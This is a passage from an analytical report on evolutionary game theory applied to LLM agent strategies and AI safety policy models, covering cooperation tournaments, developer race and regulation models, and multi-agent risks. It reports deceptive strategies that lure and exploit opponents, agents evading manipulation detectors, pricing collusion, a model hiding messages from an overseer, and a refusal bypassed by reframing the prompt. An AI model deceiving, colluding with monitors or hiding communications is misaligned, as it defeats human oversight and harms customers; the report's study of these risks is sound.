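The strategies then competed in a Moran process with 12 players and matches of 1,000 rounds. Players passed on their attitude, and before every match each player drew a random strategy from the 25 with its attitude. The researchers chose this design so that selection would act on attitudes and not on individual strategies. One excellent exploiter among the 25 aggressive strategies therefore could not spread by itself. There was no mutation, and each run ended when all 12 players had the same attitude.

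*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company's own model translated its strategies into code, so differences between companies may partly reflect programming ability. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a study of four Chinese models, avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini for every translation.

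The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players. In each cell, the first figure is for populations that began with four players of each attitude, and the second is for populations that began with eight aggressive players and two players of each of the other attitudes. If payoffs made no difference, the figures would be 33 and 67.

| Model | Direct | Scenario | Self-critique |
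|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 66 | 13 / 35 | 19 / 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 36 | 14 / 41 | 16 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 12 | 5 / 32 | 23 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 | 24 / 65 | 21 / 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 36 | 19 / 60 | 27 / 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 22 | 12 / 46 | 4 / 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 37 | 13 / 48 | 16 / 44 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 19 | 14 / 36 | 12 / 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 17 | 18 / 57 | 13 / 38 |
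| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 45 | 21 / 70 | 23 / 55 |

Aggressive players were at a disadvantage in every balanced population. They exceeded their starting share only once, when GLM-5.1 wrote strategies from the scenario prompt and aggressive players began in the majority.

GPT-4o's 66% with the direct prompt is close to what the payoffs predict. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round from each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 3.00 from each other but only 1.55 from the aggressive ones. In a population with eight aggressive players, these averages give all three attitudes about 1.94 per round. No attitude has an advantage, so the aggressive players win roughly in proportion to their starting share.

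### What the labels conceal

Self-critique raised the share of aggressive outcomes in balanced populations for all ten models. Willis and colleagues warn that self-critique could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable, but it often did this by making them more cooperative. With the direct prompt, two aggressive strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 1.00 per round from each other, the payoff from constant mutual defection. After self-critique, they earned 2.43. An "aggressive" outcome is therefore much less harmful after self-critique, and the percentages alone don't show how much cooperation was lost.

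Strategies labelled "cooperative" and "neutral" often behaved almost identically. With the direct prompt and no errors, most models' cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round. Neither attitude then had much selective advantage over the other, so chance largely decided which took over.

This makes the main figure in the extension hard to interpret. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the cooperative attitude was the most frequent winner in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. The figure was originally nine, but rose to ten after the correction of two Gemini 3.1 Pro sets that had contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. For the Chinese models, the count was six of twelve, and it rose to nine when the later study had a different model retranslate about a tenth of the strategies. With the direct prompt, the share of aggressive outcomes changed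 by at most four percentage points.

Errors reduced cooperation more consistently. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive outcomes became more common in balanced populations for all eight newer models with every prompt, reaching 14–44%. Two TFT players with this error rate would spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points per round. Two cooperative strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the direct prompt handled errors even worse, averaging 2.07, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.62.

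Comparisons between companies are less consistent. The extension found Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative, and it cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as finding a similar pattern in move-by-move play. But it also cites a study of the donation game with older models, in which Claude cooperated most and GPT-4o least. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies and between generations of models, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how the company's next model will play.

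### Larger groups

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to reciprocity because a player can retaliate against the one opponent who defected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies group games in which players see only how many others cooperated in the last round. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies under a "collective" instruction and 512 under a "selfish" one.

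The researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. Users played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy others who earned more. Each user's model and instruction also occasionally changed at random. In the public goods game, contributions doubled and the group shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the resource game, players harvested a shared stock that regrew more slowly if they took too much.

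The table shows the share of users with the collective instruction at the end of the simulations, followed by welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40%, welfare 65% | 11%, welfare 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, welfare 57% | 9%, welfare 23% |
| Shared resource | 56%, welfare 91% | 19%, welfare 15% |

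In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n from its own contribution in a group of n. The net loss is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97, nearly twice as much, in a group of 64. Each player in the larger group also has less influence on the count that others respond to. Retaliation hurts cooperators and defectors alike. The researchers suggest that small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of collective players, whose high payoffs encouraged others to copy them.

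These simulations allow far more varied behaviour than two or three classical strategies would, but selection still acts on only six types, one for each combination of three models and two instructions. Users who change type draw from strategies the models have already written. The models do not write new strategies during the simulation to restore cooperation when it is failing or to exploit it when it is succeeding.

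### Refining strategies against known opponents

In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* (2026), language models write complete Python strategies, analyse how they performed in a tournament and produce improved versions. Successful strategies enter a "Hall of Fame", a growing archive of opponents that later versions must face. Across five models, this process produced cooperative strategies that outperformed standard reciprocal ones. It also produced deceptive strategies that disguised themselves, drew the opponent into cooperating and then exploited it.

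This comes closer to an open-ended strategy set than the experiments with fixed attitudes did, because a model can respond to a weakness it has seen. Keeping old exploiters in the archive also changes selection, since a strategy that stops retaliating continues to lose payoff to them. Defectors supplied by frequent mutation protected generous tit-for-tat from AllC in a similar way. Strategies that do well against an archive may therefore be less secure in a population where past opponents have disappeared.

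In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an opponent's source code and writes the best response it can find as a program. It then revises the program using the payoffs from play and tests for programming errors. Players repeat this process against each other's latest programs. A language model can read a policy written as code, whereas a neural network's parameters are hard for another player to interpret.

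The method solved several coordination games and a foraging task in which agents must work together on a grid. These results give little evidence of how it would perform in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect. In a one-round dilemma, players who repeatedly chose best replies would run into the bootstrapping problem that Oesterheld and colleagues described, and would reach cooperation only if one of them started with a suitable conditional program, such as FairBot.

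### Tit-for-tat in the training data

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including decades of writing about tit-for-tat (TFT). Willis and colleagues found that the cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperated first and then broadly followed TFT. Even when the prompt described a trade negotiation, both models seemed to identify the game's structure and used ideas from game theory.

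With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies averaged 1.004 per round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 0.999. These are exactly the payoffs of AllD and TFT over 1,000 rounds, though grim trigger would earn the same as TFT. The model could have written any strategy, but its 75 programs behaved in these matches much like AllD and TFT. Other sets were more varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, for example, often compared the two players' running totals.

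Training can also affect which strategies a model will write. Willis and colleagues first tried a scenario about academics who could hide findings from a colleague, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. They suggest that training models to match human values may explain the models' cooperative tendencies. Familiarity with TFT could produce much the same behaviour, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

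Changing the game can show whether a model is repeating a familiar answer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses some versions with a new cover story and new action names, and others with different payoffs. In one version of the repeated dilemma, cooperating always gives a higher payoff than defecting, so a model that works from the payoffs should cooperate whatever its opponent does. A model that repeats the usual strategy may still retaliate. The researchers separately ask whether the model recognizes the game.

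*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that changing how a prompt described a prisoner's dilemma or presented past moves, without changing the payoffs, affected how often models cooperated and how much they earned. Such differences can alter the outcome of an evolutionary simulation, since a small change in average payoffs may decide which attitude takes over.

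The results remain relevant to real systems even though they depend on training data, because deployed models will have been trained on the same literature. But this dependence limits what the results can show about open-ended strategy sets. In a population of programs, a language model acts as a mutation scheme that heavily favours well-known strategies. Using a newer model or a different prompt changes the mutation scheme, which matters most for strategies that earn the same payoff, such as AllC and TFT.

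Newer models have surpassed all those in these experiments, including the four in *Not a Monolith* (August 2026). Better models may write strategies that retaliate more effectively, exploit more effectively, or both. The existing results show no clear trend. With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in balanced populations were almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while GPT-5.4 Mini produced far fewer aggressive outcomes than GPT-4o.

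### Whether anyone searched for an exploiter

In the experiments with fixed attitudes, models wrote aggressive strategies without seeing the programs they would face, and even the self-critique prompt gave them no results from play. The low success of these strategies therefore shows how well a model can exploit programs it has not seen. A model that could study its target might do much better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents did see their opponents' earlier programs and still gained little, which is stronger evidence that the cooperative agents could defend themselves. But both sides used the same model, and the opponents could rewrite their programs after every meta-round. A fixed program that many people copied would be an easier target.

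*RevengeBench* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a coding agent tries to beat a program that never changes. The agent revises its strategy over five rounds of 30 simulations each. It sees either no code, a reconstruction of the target's code based on its behaviour, or the actual code. The instructions discourage tricks that work only against the target's exact code. Researchers could use the same procedure on the programs that prevail in cooperative populations.

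Such a search would still miss indirect invasions. When δ is at least 2/3, an agent with full access to TFT's code would correctly find nothing to exploit. But AllC earns as much as TFT in a TFT population, so it could still spread there, and AllD could then invade. A fuller test would have a model write two programs, one that earns as much as the common strategy and another that profits once the first has spread. None of these experiments included that task.

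## Safety claims built on models with two or three strategies

Several published arguments about AI policy rest on evolutionary models with only two or three strategies per player. The players are usually companies, users or regulators, who copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Other arguments apply similar reasoning to AI agents. In each case, adding a missing strategy to the model can show how much the conclusion depends on leaving it out.

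### The race between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers competing to be the first to dominate some field with AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE), at a cost of c, or ignores them (UNSAFE), which costs nothing and multiplies its speed by s. The developers share a market benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always plays SAFE needs W rounds to finish, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, and it then loses that round's benefit.

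The model has three strategies: always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU) and conditionally safe (CS). These are AllC, AllD and TFT under different names. The table gives the row developer's average payoff per round when b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000 and p_r = 0.6, with no chance of discovery.

| | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| AU | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| CS | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

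Two AS developers share the prize, so each earns 50 per round from it, plus 1 from the market. Against AS, AU finishes in two thirds of the time AS needs and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. CS does little better than AS against AU, because AU is already ahead when CS responds.

In a race short enough for the prize to matter most, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe, provided that p_r > 1 − 1/s. Selection favours AS and CS over AU only if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), where "favours" means that a single safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse. At s = 1.5, these conditions divide the values of p_r into three zones.

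| Risk of disaster | Best for developers as a group | Favoured by selection | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harms |

With five developers, the middle zone extends to 0.94, because a single unsafe competitor is enough to win the race. In a very long race, the prize hardly matters and CS players can retaliate effectively. Han and colleagues found that selection can then favour safety even where developers would earn more by taking risks, and they recommend promoting risk-taking there.

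"Harms" has a narrow meaning in this model because welfare includes only developers' payoffs. An extension lets a disaster also reduce the earnings of other developers in the race, but it still leaves out effects on users and bystanders. The model therefore cannot show that unsafe development is good for society when p_r is low.

Later studies added ways to enforce safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) introduced PS, a strategy that always plays SAFE and slows down a rival that has just played an unsafe round, at some loss to its own speed. If PS can stop an unsafe rival completely by giving up as much speed as the rival loses, selection favours PS over AU throughout the middle zone. But sanctions can suppress risk-taking in the bottom zone, where developers as a group would benefit from it. Rewards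 that speed up safe rivals avoid this problem in several scenarios.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can pledge to be safe, and only those who break a pledge are punished. Developers who openly refuse to pledge can therefore take risks without punishment, and they prevail when the risk of disaster is low. PS prevails at intermediate risk. The model also includes a strategy, AU-in, that pledges safety and then acts unsafely, but its partner always detects the cheating.

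Other extensions change the setting. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, places unequal developers on networks that determine who competes with whom. This line of work still centres on the choice between SAFE and UNSAFE, as *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes in its summary.

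### A developer that only appears safe

The calculations in this subsection are original to this report. They keep the published payoffs and add one strategy, hidden-unsafe (HU), which plays UNSAFE in every round but looks SAFE to everyone else.

HU changes almost nothing in a short race without sanctions, because AU already wins without hiding, but it makes a difference once PS can punish. The next table uses the same numbers as before and assumes sanctions strong enough to stop both the unsafe developer and the punisher.

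| | PS | AU | HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | 51 | −1 | 0.6 |
| AU | 0 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| HU | 61.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 |

Among PS developers, who earn 51, a lone AU developer earns 0, but a lone HU developer earns 61 and can spread immediately. If HU takes over, everyone earns 30.8. PS developers treat HU developers exactly as AS developers would, so selection favours HU over PS up to a risk of 0.78. Selection again favours unsafe development throughout the middle zone, where sanctions had made safety prevail.

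Sanctions can work even if PS often fails to detect HU. Suppose PS detects an HU developer with probability q at the start of the race and then stops it. At p_r = 0.6, a lone HU developer earns less than the PS developers once q exceeds about 16%, and a q of 50% is enough anywhere in the middle zone. For selection to favour PS in the sense used above, q must be higher, about 68% at p_r = 0.6. Hiding may also slow a developer down. At p_r = 0.6, a lone HU developer would lose its advantage if its speed fell from 1.5 to below about 1.25.

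Voluntary pledges have the same weakness. A developer that pledges safety and hides its violations escapes even severe punishment, so it earns what HU earns against PS, and both pay the same fee for pledging. Han and colleagues found that cheats can persist when punishment is inefficient, and they stress that developers need an effective way to punish violations.

In a very long race, HU changes the result even without sanctions, because CS never retaliates against it. The table gives the risk of disaster above which each statement is true, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of discovery.

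| Statement | True above p_r = |
|---|---|
| Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | 0.50 |
| Selection favours AS over AU | 0.64 |
| Selection favours CS over AU | 0.25 |
| Selection favours CS over HU | 0.64 |

In the published model, CS prevails over AU at risks between 0.25 and 0.50, although developers would earn more by being unsafe, and this is the argument for promoting risk-taking. When HU is added, selection favours unsafe development throughout that range, so risk-taking needs no promotion. The conflict between what selection favours and what earns developers the most moves to risks between 0.50 and 0.64, where developers would earn more if all were safe but selection favours HU over both AS and CS. The policy implication therefore changes from promoting risk-taking to promoting safety.

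The figure of 0.25 also depends on a questionable omission in the published payoffs, which do not reduce CS's payoff for the risk of disaster when it copies AU's unsafe moves. Reducing it at the same rate as AU's would raise the figure to 0.50 and remove the original case for promoting risk-taking at these parameter values. HU's threshold would stay at 0.64, since CS still plays safe against HU.

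The incentive model also leaves out strategies that need no deception. In it, only safe developers can slow down a rival, and only after the rival has been unsafe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real developers might interfere with competitors for worse reasons, for example through cyberattacks. This omission could matter, because cooperation in García and Traulsen's group game collapsed once every pattern of punishment was allowed.

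### Trust between users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three populations with two strategies each. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it or do not. Developers build safe systems, at an extra cost c_P, or unsafe ones. Regulators either enforce safety rules, at a cost c_R, or do not. If x is the share of users who trust and z the share of regulators who enforce, safe developers earn

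uxz − c_P

more than unsafe ones, where u is the penalty for unsafe development.

In the basic model, regulators always earn more by not enforcing, so a large penalty is useless. One remedy is to let users see which regulators enforce the rules and trust only systems under those regulators. This gives regulators a reason to enforce, because they receive funding only when users adopt a system. With benefits of 4 for each group, this conditional trust could produce safe development and full trust at c_R = 0.5, but not at c_R = 5.

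The following calculation, like the one for the race model, is this report's own. It adds a developer that hides its unsafe work. If regulators catch this developer with probability q, the expected penalty falls from u to qu. With full trust, full enforcement and the study's values of u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, a developer does better by hiding than by complying whenever q is below one third. Conditional trust does not correct this, because users observe whether regulators enforce the rules but not whether a particular system is safe. Regulators can keep enforcing the rules sincerely while every developer evades them. If unsafe systems do users net harm, users will eventually stop adopting them, and regulators will lose their funding.

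*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play a version of this game, again with two options per actor. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) gave users more options. Users and developers in their model interact for several rounds, and trust means checking less often, since each check lowers the user's payoff. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or play a version of TFT that checks every round. They can also check until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, or several unsafe ones, and then check only occasionally. Developers are still either always safe or always unsafe.

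The study found three long-run outcomes: safe systems in wide use, unsafe systems in wide use, and unsafe systems that nobody adopts. The first outcome was stable if the penalty for unsafe development exceeded the cost of safety. When the penalty was too small, low checking costs could still keep developers building safe systems, while moderate costs led to cycles and high costs ended in no adoption. In simulations with learning agents, more exploration let safe development persist at higher checking costs, because exploration keeps some vigilant users in the population, much as frequent mutation protected generous tit-for-tat.

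The obvious missing strategy is a developer that behaves safely until users stop checking. With the study's main parameter values, a developer earns 4 from each adoption, safety costs 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and the game lasts ten rounds, so a developer that is always safe earns 35 in total. A developer could instead be safe only for the first three rounds, when the user always checks. If the user then checks 25% of the later rounds and stops adopting after finding a problem, this developer earns about 24, by this report's own calculation. It would earn more than the safe developer only if users checked fewer than about 3.6% of the later rounds. This supports Bashir and colleagues' conclusion that occasional checks can be enough.

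A developer that can tell when a user is checking is much harder to deter. If it is unsafe only in unchecked rounds, it earns 37.1 and never loses the user. The user earns 14.8 before the cost of checking, compared with 40 from a safe developer. Raising the penalty above 0.5 would deter such a developer only if the authority imposing it could find violations that users miss. Bashir and colleagues list the small set of strategies and the absence of hidden information among their model's limitations.

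### Claims about the agents themselves

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of risks from interacting AI agents. It discusses repetition, commitment and transparency as possible supports for cooperation, but does not predict that they will be enough.

The survey's evidence on repeated interaction is discouraging. In a benchmark called GovSim, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Agents often responded to overuse by taking more themselves, which hastened the collapse. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But the difficulty is partly structural, because retaliation in a group also hurts cooperators, as it did in Willis and colleagues' simulations.

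Reputation systems require agents to agree on what earns a good reputation. In the model that García and Traulsen discuss, cooperation collapsed once each player's standard for judging others could evolve. Anyone who claims that reputation will sustain cooperation among AI agents therefore needs to explain what keeps the agents' standards from changing.

On transparency, Hammond and colleagues cite work on programs that read each other's code, but call many of the results "very much theoretical". They also note that methods in which agents shape each other's learning had not transferred to language-model agents when they wrote, though Piche and colleagues have since adapted one. Hammond and colleagues warn against interventions that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, since independent companies will build different agents. Even transparent agents may run different code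 from the code they display.

The opposite claim is that selection will favour selfish or deceptive agents. Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that evolution gave humans some traits that lead to conflict, such as vengefulness and dishonesty, and suggest that competitive training could give AI systems similar traits. Their argument is strongest when selection rewards agents for outscoring their opponents. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, for example, AllD outscored most of its opponents but was not among the leaders by average payoff, so selecting for matches won would have favoured it.

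The survey's evolutionary evidence comes from an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations inherited successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time across generations. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Selection operated in all three cases, so it does not always favour selfishness, and its effect may depend on the strategies that agents bring. The experiment covered only three models, with five runs of each, so it cannot establish which result is typical.

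Evidence for deception is more direct but comes from training individual agents. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, an agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders. In another, agents adapted a form of market manipulation to evade improving detectors, but the changes that helped them avoid detection made the manipulation less effective. The hidden developer in the race model may face a similar trade-off.

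Hammond and colleagues ask whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance, and say such questions remain largely unanswered. They recommend more open-ended simulations, tests against more varied opponents, and studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

### When cooperation harms others

Cooperation counts as success in most of the models in this report because they include only the players' payoffs. But two sellers who both keep prices high are also cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting means undercutting the other seller. Their customers pay the higher prices but are not players in the game.

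*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as pricing above the competitive level by algorithms that nobody designed to collude. Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training, and competitors could sometimes exploit them. Language models can start setting prices from written instructions, so the need for long training is much less of an obstacle.

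A typical experiment puts two agents in a simulated market for many rounds. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), two GPT-4o agents sold similar products for 300 rounds, with customers dividing between them according to price. The paper reports three runs under each of two prompts, one labelled collusive and the other competitive. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. Some models kept prices above the competitive equilibrium, and at least one did so in both kinds of market, so adding a third seller does not always restore competition.

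Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. These algorithms were simpler than language models, but the result shows that the concern applies to real markets as well as simulations.

The range of strategies also matters for collusion between pricing agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually matched identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real sellers may use different models, instructions and information. A more varied population could include an agent that undercuts the others, and customers would benefit if cooperation collapsed. Indirect invasions, which are a threat where cooperation is desirable, could help break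 up a cartel. Regulators might also have reason to limit the strategies available to pricing agents, since Hammond and colleagues cite a result that allowing only coarser price steps can obstruct collusion.

Collusion could also undermine safety measures that depend on one AI system checking another. Handshakes, readable code and a preference for similar agents can help two systems cooperate, but they could also help a monitor collude with the system it monitors. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 managed 26% of the time to pass hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer detecting them. The researchers had instructed the model to hide the messages, so the experiment shows that it can collude, but not that it tends to.

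### The case for small models

Small models are easy to justify when their purpose is to isolate a mechanism. Han and colleagues call their model a baseline and note that there are no easily accessible data on the AI race. They say other strategies are possible but keep to three for simplicity. With three strategies, a reader can see why the length of the race matters. Retaliation against an unsafe developer has time to work in a long race, but in a short one it comes too late because the developer's early lead decides who gets the prize. A simulation with thousands of strategies might produce the same pattern but make the cause harder to see.

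Alalawi and colleagues likewise describe their model as a tool for "thinking through what assumptions policymakers must make". It does this well in showing that penalties are useless unless regulators have a reason to enforce them. Adding a hidden defector reveals a further assumption, that regulators can find violations, without refuting that result. The model is so small that the calculation takes only a few lines.

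The defence is weaker when a model's thresholds become policy advice. Han and colleagues describe their race model as directly useful to policymakers and recommend promoting risk-taking in one zone of a long race. Unlike the point about early leads, that advice depends on the assumption that there are no hidden unsafe developers. Advice that sanctions or pledges will secure safety depends on the same assumption.

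Forecasting would require much more than a larger strategy set, including realistic payoffs, mutation schemes and estimates of how often developers or agents can deceive one another. A model that only explains a mechanism doesn't need these. But anyone who uses such a model to support a safety measure should at least add the strategies people would have most reason to try once the measure was in force.
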